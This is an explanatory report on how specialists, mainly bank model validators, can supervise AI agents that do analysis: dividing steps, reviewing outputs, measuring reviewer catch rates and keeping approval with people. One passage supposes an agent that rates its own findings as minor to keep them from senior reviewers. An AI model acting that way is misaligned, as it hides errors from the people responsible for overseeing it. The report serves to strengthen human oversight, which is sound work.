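# Supervising AI that does the analysis: how to divide work, review outputs and keep human judgement effective

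## What changes when analysts supervise an analysis instead of doing it

Supervising AI that does the analysis is becoming part of the job for specialists who trained to do it by hand, such as programmers, data analysts and the people who check a bank's credit models. Execution means preparing data, running tests, interpreting results and writing findings oneself. Supervision means setting the task, limits and checks for an AI system that does this work, then reviewing the work and answering for it. The system is often an agent, which plans several steps and carries them out with tools, without a person directing each one.

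The change is easy to see in banks, which already separate the people who build a model from the people who check it. Model validation is an independent assessment of whether a quantitative model works as intended and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, meaning its assumptions, the choice of data, and the developers' judgements and tests. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what then happened. One form is back-testing, which the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used to build the model. Ongoing monitoring means checking whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets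 change.

### One scorecard, before and after

A credit scorecard turns facts about a loan applicant into a number, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a cutoff. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built a very small synthetic scorecard and planted faults in it, to work out how a bank should judge an agent that helps with validation. The scorecard has one input, utilisation, which is the share of available credit that the applicant already uses. It sorts applicants into three bins, with edges at 0.3 and 0.8, and gives each bin a "weight of evidence" (WoE), which is higher where good payers are more common:

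WoE = ln [ P(bin | good payer) / P(bin | defaulter) ]

From the weight follow the probability of default (PD) and the score:

z = −2.0 − 0.8 × WoE

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln [ (1 − PD) / (50 × PD) ]

A score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1 that the applicant repays, and every 20 points double the odds. The bank approves applicants who score 550 or above. An applicant with utilisation of 0.9 falls in the high bin, whose weight is −0.4. That gives a probability of default of about 15.7% and a score of 536, so the bank declines the application.

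Suppose an analyst validates this scorecard by hand, with access to the developers' documents, the outcome records and the software the bank runs. They recompute scores from the written specification and compare them with the software's. In one version of the case, the software has +0.7 where the specification has −0.4, and the applicant at 0.9 scores 561 and gets the loan. In another, the software puts a utilisation of exactly 0.8 in the middle bin when it belongs in the high one. The PD is then 4.6 percentage points too low and the score 11.5 points too high, but the applicant still falls short of 550, so an analyst who compared only the decisions would miss the error.

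The analyst then turns to outcomes. The developers' note describes the calibration as acceptable, meaning that predicted defaults lie close to actual ones, but in customer segment B the model predicted 20 defaults and 45 borrowers defaulted. The analyst finishes with a study of the input features. The developers give counts by district, but they don't break districts down by group of applicants or give evidence on how the feature affects who gets approved. Because the problem is missing information rather than a wrong number, the analyst can only spot it by knowing what such a study should contain. The analyst then writes up the findings, rates how serious each one is and argues with the developers about what to change.

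Automation takes over this work in two different ways that are easily confused. Some of it goes to deterministic tests, which are programmed checks that always give the same result on the same input. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's design, a grid of 40 inputs covers the bin edges, values just beside them and every kind of invalid or missing entry. It exposes both software faults without a language model, but it doesn't catch Segment B or the district study. Segment B can also be caught automatically, because once someone has thought of comparing predicted and actual defaults segment by segment, a program can do it every time.

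Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built a team of AI agents to review a model at the card company Discover. One agent checks the model's documentation against a modelling guide, one rebuilds the model to see whether its results hold, one assesses conceptual soundness, one tests the model on distorted data, and one writes the report. A "judge" agent reviews the others' work and advises a human expert, who assigns the tasks and steps in when an agent fails to correct its own errors. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long overtaken, so the division of labour is now more relevant than the agents' performance.

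Put together, the scorecard's validation changes hands roughly like this:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Analyst, often while working | Analyst approves a plan before the run |
| Recomputing scores, probing bin edges | Analyst | Deterministic tests |
| Comparing the developers' claims with the evidence | Analyst | Agent proposes claims and further tests |
| Writing findings | Analyst | Agent drafts, analyst corrects |
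| Rating severity, approving, closing | Analyst | Analyst |
| Setting the agent's tools, data access and budget | No such task | Analyst |
| Checking the agent's work | No such task | Analyst |

The work in the bottom two rows takes significant time. Ahmadi Achachlouei's sample contract caps a run at 300 seconds, 16 tool calls and five dollars, and somebody has to choose such figures and notice when they are wrong. The design also counts the hours people spend checking and rewriting against any time the agent saves. Whether the agent saves enough time to make up for those hours is unknown, because the published results come from scripted stand-ins and nobody has yet run a real agent through the exercise. The new work also arises outside banks. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervision of automation into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing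 problems, intervening and learning from experience. An analyst who did the validation by hand did some of all six, but always with the data open in front of them.

### Which stages the machine takes, and how closely a person follows

A plan for handing over a validation needs to break the task into stages. To help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same split to information-processing jobs, and validation is one of these. For segment B, gathering means pulling the outcome records, and analysing means counting defaults against predictions. Deciding means judging whether 45 defaults against 20 predicted is a finding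 and how serious it is. Acting means filing the finding and delaying the model's approval.

A bank can automate each stage to a different degree. Ahmadi Achachlouei's design gives most of the gathering and analysis to programs and the agent, lets the agent propose decisions, and bars it from the action stage, so it may never set severity, approve or close. This is probably the right default, but a person who makes the decision without gathering the evidence decides from what the machine gathered. Even if an agent returned every document in the district file, accurately summarised, the analyst would still have to think of the table that nobody had made.

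How closely a person follows the work is a separate choice, and there are three basic arrangements. In step-by-step approval, the agent waits for a person's approval before each step. In exception handling, the agent runs on its own and a person sees only the cases that a rule or the agent itself flags. In after-the-fact review, a person checks all or some of the results once the agent has finished. Deciding by rule which outputs a person reviews is called routing. Exception handling always needs routing, and after-the-fact review needs it when there is too much to read.

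Step-by-step approval can make review less careful, although it sounds the strictest of the three. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. They suggest that the agent complete a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Exception handling saves the most labour but shows the reviewer the least. If an agent accepts the developers' claim that calibration is acceptable, it raises no exception, and no human reviews segment B. After-the-fact review gives the fullest picture but suits only work that people can still undo, which is mostly true of validation until the bank starts lending on the model. A team can combine the three, for example by approving the test plan in advance, letting the tests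 run and reviewing the whole draft at the end.

### What the analyst learned by doing the work

Execution used to produce two things, a report and an analyst who knew the model. Only the report appears on anyone's list of deliverables.

Someone who has built the table of defaults by segment knows how large segment B is, how much the counts vary from year to year, and which field arrived half empty and had to be patched. They have formed expectations, mostly without trying, so the claim that calibration is acceptable seems wrong to them when they read it. A supervisor who reads the same claim in a tidy draft has no such expectations to compare it with.

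Bainbridge (1983) described the same thing in control-room operators in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and cockpits. Experienced operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge also suggested that operators may learn little about the plant from a display they can take in without effort, because people remember material better the more they have had to work out its meaning. Analysts reading a fluent, well-organised report from an agent would face the same problem.

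There is some sign among programmers that supervising work leaves people less familiar with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who oversee coding agents become "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review, and find even simple problems hard to fix. Supervisors therefore have to become familiar with an analysis in other ways, by going through the raw records before they open the draft, working out a few of the figures themselves, or doing some validations entirely themselves. Each of these takes hours that handing over the analysis was supposed to save.

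### Bainbridge's argument

Lost familiarity is part of a longer argument that starts with the designer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever is feasible and leaves them the tasks that could not be automated. Those leftover tasks, which nobody planned as a job, amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators who take over from an automated system need to know the process. They develop this knowledge only through use and feedback, and they can retrieve it easily only if they use it often, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. But operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average, and supervising has given them less practice than doing the work would have.

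Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem because, as Bainbridge observes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

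Bainbridge calls it an impossible task for a person to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than people do. The checker cannot keep up with the computation and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds the checker should overrule the machine.

Finally, Bainbridge notes that the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and the system relied on their skills without anyone having planned for it. The next generation will not have those skills. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

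The half-hour limit and the sudden takeover are control-room problems that don't apply to a validation team. A validator has days, can stop the run and can redo a calculation, and Bainbridge notes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The task described as impossible is also more feasible for deterministic tests, because someone can verify the program carefully once and then rely on it to repeat itself. Verifying an agent once is not enough, because its next output may differ on the same material. The reviewer must either redo the work, which uses up the time saved, or judge whether the output looks acceptable. The point about knowledge applies fully to validators because it doesn't depend on time pressure.

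In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies persist. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, so for agents in particular the claim is best read as a well-motivated worry. Two related effects have been studied experimentally for longer in other kinds of automation. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence.

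### What effective challenge asks of a supervisor

Validation exists to get bad models changed. US regulators call doing this properly "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes at any point from a model's development to its monitoring in use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The regulators' 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so applying these conditions to someone who supervises AI agents is an extrapolation. It is a fairly safe one because the scorecard being validated is still an ordinary statistical model.

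Supervisors need enough expertise to do the analysis themselves. Without it, they can check only that a report has all its sections and that its numbers are consistent, and the report on the district study would pass both checks.

Independence becomes harder to keep. Validators have always needed distance from the developers, but a supervisor can lose it without speaking to them, by reading a draft that reflects their view. One of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scripted stand-ins adopts the developers' statements, including all three false ones planted in the case. The set-up at Discover has a different weakness, because one human expert instructs both the agents that build the model and the agents that validate it. That is convenient for a demonstration, but a bank would struggle to describe it as independent.

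Standing and influence cannot pass to an agent, which is the best reason for reserving decisions about severity, approval and closure for people. To have influence, supervisors also need to understand the analysis themselves, because they will eventually have to persuade a model owner who knows the scorecard in detail and does not want to rebuild it. A supervisor who can only repeat the agent's draft will not win that argument, whatever their formal position.

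### A thousand outputs

An invented example illustrates the scale of these problems. An agent in a bank's validation team produces 1,000 analysis outputs a quarter, where an output is any piece of work that a reviewer could accept or reject, such as a test result with its interpretation or a drafted finding. Of these outputs, 50 are wrong, and nobody knows which. The 5% error rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for any current system, though it falls within the range that Okpala and colleagues gave for theirs, a 1–10% chance that an output would not match expectations.

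A few of the 50 wrong outputs will be obvious because the code crashes or a deterministic test fails. The dangerous ones are silent errors, which look complete and pass the visible checks, like a draft that repeats the developers' claim about segment B. The measure that matters for a reviewer is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs under review that they identify as wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 outputs unread is right 950 times, so their accuracy is 95% but their catch rate is zero. A reviewer who reads everything and catches 30 of the 50 has a catch rate of 60%, and the other 20 wrong outputs still go into the bank's files.

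Nobody can calculate the catch rate in ordinary work, because that requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A team can measure it with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the work on purpose. The catch rate also covers only the outputs the reviewer sees. If the team reviews a random tenth of the outputs after the fact, the sample will include about 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so even a perfect reviewer will leave about 45 undetected.

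## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Reviewers catch errors, but they also change outputs that were right, and the catch rate doesn't count those changes.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer checks all 100, corrects 4 of the 10 errors and overturns 5 of the 90 right answers. Together they get 90 + 4 − 5 = 89 right, one fewer than the AI alone, even though the reviewer corrected 40% of the errors and left about 94% of the right answers unchanged.

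The general condition is that corrections must outnumber wrongful reversals. Write a for the AI's accuracy, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and r for the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

Accuracy of the pair = a + (1 − a) × c − a × r

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × c > a × r, or c / r > a / (1 − a)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to be nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer just to keep accuracy the same. At 95%, the ratio is 19. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of about 7, which would raise an AI's accuracy from 80% to almost 84% but lower it from 95% to about 92%. So a reviewer who improved results last year can make them worse once the AI improves, even if the reviewer works in the same way.

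In the invented bank with 1,000 outputs a quarter, a reviewer who catches 30 of the 50 wrong outputs reduces the number of errors only if they spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 right ones, or about 3%. This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. That is true for yes-or-no questions, but a reviewer who spots a faulty finding may replace it with another faulty one.

The formula also weights all errors equally, but they are seldom equally bad. If leaving an error in place does more than 1.25 times as much harm as overturning a right answer, the reviewer who made 4 corrections and 5 reversals improved the results overall. Complementarity requires the pair to outperform the person working alone as well as the AI.

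### What the averages over many experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. They searched three databases for work from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74 of 5,126 papers, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

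Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, AI helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have given better results.

Which of the two comparisons matters depends on the options an organisation has. A bank that must have a person answer for its validations can't use the agent alone, so the gain over unaided analysts is a fair reason to give them the agent. Comparing analysts and agent together with whichever does better alone shows whether the analysts' review makes the agent's work more accurate.

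The average combines two kinds of task with different results. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. On creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between their answers. Validation includes both kinds of task, since drafting a finding with an agent is creation and approving or rejecting the finished draft is a decision.

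Relative strength mattered even more. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that the meta-analysis describes used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
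| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people overturned correct AI answers more often than they fixed wrong ones, by 4 in every 100 cases. On the birds, corrections exceeded wrongful reversals by 17 in every 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If they are right, we can measure the problem that worried Bainbridge, in which a person has to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

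The systems studied in the meta-analysis are old, and most are classifiers rather than generative AI. The headline result is also less settled than it seems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23.

The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set:

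| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The last two columns are not good evidence of a decline, because the confidence intervals overlap and the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. The newer figure also comes from a small part of the data, since only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. The pattern has held despite a change of technology and a nearly complete change of studies. It still may not hold for the newest models, because peer-reviewed experiments are published long after the models they used came out, and the 2026 analysis excludes preprints.

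*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of supervised AI analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers supervised. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages themselves and had an agent from a different model family check another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the papers it rechecked. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors, so the pooled figures deserve a little more caution than their decimal places suggest.

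*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and argues that most of their experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Joint results were somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions turned out, though the paper calls this finding tentative. The objection is reasonable, since new validators also need time to learn. But such feedback is less useful to credit-model validators, who must wait months or years to see whether borrowers default.

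### Radiologists and an AI that was better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why a human-AI pair loses accuracy, which averages over experiments can't explain. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with only the X-ray, some with an AI's predictions added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both. The AI was an image classifier that gave a probability for each condition and had no access to the histories. Accuracy here means agreement with the consensus of five experienced chest radiologists.

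The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions closed about 18% of the usual gap between their estimates and the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the standard by 4%. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the AI's predictions did not help.

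The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the radiologists did with what someone combining the evidence perfectly would have done. Their model is written in log odds, where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

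ln(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × ln(odds from own reading)

The evidence term measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the AI is to give that prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the evidence term after allowing for what they have already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own reading, and the model fitted best under the assumption that they made no such allowance.

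They therefore gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as new evidence, although it came from the same image they had just examined.

A hypothetical case shows how the second mistake does harm. A condition occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. If the AI usually gives 60% for a shadow like that, its 30% is evidence against the diagnosis, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. But 30% looks like support when compared with the 10% base rate, and a radiologist who gives the AI the average weight would multiply the odds by about 1.4. In the real data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing it, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

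Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who gives the AI too little weight, but handles their own evidence properly, never does worse for having seen its output. Seeing it can make decisions worse only when people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

Analysts can make the same mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and machines doing research may agree because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. In the scorecard case, an analyst could mistake a draft that merely repeats the developers' claim about calibration for a second opinion.

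Results in routine use may differ from those in experiments, since people have years to get used to a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

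The drop in rejections may reflect learning or complacency. The pair improved if most of the early rejections overturned correct AI readings. But if many of them corrected AI errors, the radiologists had stopped making those corrections, as one would expect from complacency. Agreement rates would look the same in both cases, and mortality is a rough measure of whether people are reading scans correctly.

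### Consultants inside and outside the AI's competence

Consulting work is closer to validation than reading a chest X-ray is, because consultants have to combine several sources and argue for a conclusion rather than make a single judgement. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Although the paper is recent, the consultants used an older AI model, GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023.

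About half of the consultants did 18 tasks related to a new shoe, from thinking up ideas to segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that graders scored 32% higher on average. Those who had done worse on an earlier test without AI gained the most.

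The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and a short training in how to prompt it. The evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is statistically weak, but the results give no sign that a prompting course would solve the problem.

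The researchers chose a case that the AI would get wrong, which makes the fall less surprising. It matters more that specialists working in their own field, with all the evidence in front of them, often did not notice the error. They also finished 18% sooner without the training and 30% sooner with it. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A reviewer would therefore have seen unflagged errors that were better written than the correct answers from people working alone.

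The experiment shows what happens when users can't tell which tasks are beyond the AI, wherever that boundary now lies. It isn't a reliable guide to what AI can't do, because a current model might well solve the brand case without help. It also doesn't include a score for GPT-4 alone, so the results on the shoe tasks show that the AI improved the consultants' work, but not whether the consultants improved the AI's.

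Gains from AI are also uneven outside consulting. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports very mixed productivity gains across experiments with generative AI, with substantial gains on simple tasks. Among software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer, the less experienced gained more, as the weaker consultants did. This is a problem for supervision because the people whose work improves most with an AI tend to be weaker than it, and the hotel review findings suggest that they are also the worst placed to overrule it.

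### Separate the judgements or combine them?

One response to these results is to assign each case to either a person or the AI, rather than both. Agarwal and colleagues use their data to compare three options for each patient: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They find that most patients should go to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Some patients would get a radiologist who is deliberately not shown the AI's prediction, because radiologists often use that information badly.

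Separation can produce complementarity without any review. Suppose the AI again gets 90 of 100 cases right, and its confidence is calibrated well enough to identify 30 hard cases. It gets 21 of those right and 69 of the other 70. An analyst working alone gets 85 right, including 24 of the hard 30. If the analyst takes the hard cases and the AI takes the rest, together they get 24 + 69 = 93 right. The analyst is less accurate overall but still adds three right answers, because they only need to be better on the cases they receive. The whole gain depends on routing rules that pick those cases well.

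The argument for having people and AI work on the same cases is that dividing the cases between them loses information. A radiologist who never sees a case cannot contribute the patient's history, which Agarwal and colleagues found helps. They calculated that ideally combining the radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone would be more accurate than 78% of them. They also estimated that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist working with AI would be the best option for far more patients.

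*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this disagreement mathematically. If people combine the AI's information with their own correctly, using the AI alone is never the most accurate option, because the person always has something to add. If they ignore the overlap between the two sets of information, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone. The AI has to be more capable than the person for this to happen when the overlap is moderate, but only equally capable when it is severe. The dispute is therefore mostly about how people reason, and whether training or a better process can correct it.

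A program, instead of the person, can also combine the two judgements wherever both can be expressed as numbers. The ideal combination for the radiologists was a formula that weighted the AI's prediction and the probability each radiologist gave without seeing that prediction. This approach would suit predicting whether a borrower will default much better than judging whether a district study is adequate. People might also skew their answers once they knew a formula would adjust them.

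Another way to divide work is within a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits each judgement in the peer review of research papers into ten aspects and uses the AI's output to choose which aspects to consult a person on. The final prediction combines the AI's output with the person's input. This method has so far been tested only on past reviews, and live reviewers might behave differently. But the idea carries over easily to validation. On the district study, an agent could check that the counts add up and that the documents agree with each other, while the analyst takes only the question of what evidence is missing.

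The evidence that dividing work this way helps is promising but thin. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI different parts of a task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. In the 2026 data, they found that joint performance was better when the work was divided to some extent. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

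Dividing the work by sub-task looks like the better default for a validation team. People can focus on questions where they know something the agent doesn't, and they don't have to weigh an agent's opinion that is based on the same sources as their own. Having both a person and the agent judge the same question is worthwhile when the person uses different evidence, or at least forms a judgement before seeing the agent's. The drawback of dividing the work, which accuracy scores don't measure, is that whatever the agent does alone enters the bank's files without anyone having challenged it, and a person still has to answer for it.

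### Does one-off advice resemble supervision?

Most of this evidence arguably concerns a different job from supervising agents. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. For example, participants saw a hotel review and a prediction, then clicked on an answer. Someone supervising an agent can also check its intermediate steps and send the work back.

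The objection is right on an important point. Participants in the advice experiments who doubted the AI had to substitute their own answer, but a supervisor who doubts an output can have it tested. Suppose the bank's reviewer flags 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and 40 of the 950 right ones. If the reviewer's opinion simply replaced the agent's, 940 outputs would end up right, fewer than the 950 with no review. If someone instead rechecks all 70 flagged outputs and finds the right answer each time, 980 end up right. Rechecking the 40 false alarms takes hours but doesn't reduce accuracy.

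How far this helps depends on whether a recheck can settle the matter. Recounting can settle how many defaults there were in segment B, but a recheck usually can't settle how serious the district study's gaps are, so the reviewer again has to weigh one judgement against another.

A recheck also does not help with the 20 wrong outputs that nobody flagged. Multi-step work gives supervisors more ways to follow up a suspected error, but it can also give them less reason to suspect one. The radiologists examined each X-ray themselves, whereas a supervisor who starts from the agent's draft may see only evidence that the agent selected. The overlap between supervisor and agent is therefore greater than the overlap between radiologist and AI in the experiment. The nearest comparison is the consultants with the brand case. They had the raw spreadsheet and interviews, could question the AI as often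 as they liked and did not have to accept its answer, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that they still did worse with the AI than without it.

Errors also build up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. An early mistake, such as dropping half of segment B's records while cleaning the data, leaves the later steps consistent with each other, so a reviewer who reads only the final draft would see no sign of it. To catch that mistake, the supervisor has to count the records before and after cleaning, or have a program do it.

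## How to decide which steps of an analysis to hand over

A short program can count the records on every run and stop the analysis if half of segment B goes missing, with no need for an AI agent. Programs can do much of an analysis, so a team should find out how much before asking what an agent would add.

### The order of the decisions

A team can allocate the work by making four decisions in this order:

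1. List the steps, splitting them until each has a result that someone could check.
2. Automate with deterministic tests whatever a fixed rule can check.
3. Consider an agent for the steps that remain, one at a time.
4. Reserve approval, severity ratings and waivers for people. A waiver is permission to skip a required test or to use a model despite a known problem.

"Test the scorecard's software" is too large a step to allocate as a whole. It includes recomputing the scores, trying invalid inputs, confirming that the bank runs the version the developers documented, and judging whether any difference matters. Only the first three have exact answers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls splitting a task into verifiable parts "contract-first decomposition". As *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises the rule, a team keeps splitting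 a task that is too subjective or complex to verify until it has a reliable way to verify each part. In validation, the splitting usually ends with a few judgements that nobody can verify, and those are the ones to leave with analysts.

A fixed workflow in which a language model does one narrow step is a middle option between a deterministic test and an agent. For example, the model could find the approval cutoff in the developers' document, and a program could then compare it with the cutoff in the software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with such workflows and moving to agents only when a task needs open-ended exploration or decisions along the way. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which deals with customs codes, repeats practitioners' view that when the stages are known in advance, a fixed workflow gives less variable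 results, is easier to debug and keeps costs under control. An agent makes more sense when each step depends on what the last one found, such as when an analyst finds an odd figure in one document and has to look for an explanation in another.

Even then, the agent probably needs a narrow brief. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that agents were generally more accurate when their instructions left them less freedom. They failed more often at finding the right files and delivering results to the right place than at the mathematics. Newer agents may be better at this, but a precise brief also makes the result easier to check.

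The decisions reserved for people need technical protection as well as a policy. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's design, an agent can only write proposals, and if its attempt to save its work fails, the item stays pending rather than being approved by default. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that the bank's systems have to enforce such limits, because seeing an agent obey them doesn't show that it is unable to break them. Severity ratings belong among the reserved decisions partly because they often determine who reads a finding. An agent that could rate its own findings as minor could keep them from senior reviewers.

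Banks seem cautious about handing approval over to AI. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, an article on a benchmarking study by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI models. Few use an AI judge to sign off models autonomously.

A team should also be able to change its decisions about which steps to hand over. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends keeping a register of what the team has handed over, why, and how well it has gone. It also recommends making it easy to give a step back to a person, on the grounds that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to hand over more and more.

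### What speaks for handing over a step

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that are relevant to delegation. The four that matter most in a validation are whether someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, whether the bank can undo it, and how much context the step needs.

The most important consideration is how easy the output is to check, because handing over a step that takes as long to check as to do saves no time. How easy it is can depend on what the agent finds. If an agent reports that two documents contradict each other, an analyst can check by reading those two, but if it reports no contradictions, the analyst has to read all of them. An agent that looks for problems is therefore useful as an addition to the analyst's own search but risky as a replacement for it.

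Handing over a step is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than the cost of the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent saves six hours on a step and checking takes two, so the bank saves four hours, worth $600 at $150 an hour. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, as in the invented bank with 1,000 outputs a quarter, one output in 50 contains an undetected error. Handing over the step then pays only if such an error costs less than $30,000 on average. The true limit is somewhat higher, because analysts make mistakes too. A clumsy paragraph in an appendix costs far less than that, but approving a faulty scorecard may cost far more. Tomašev and colleagues likewise note that monitoring an AI closely enough for a high-stakes task can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

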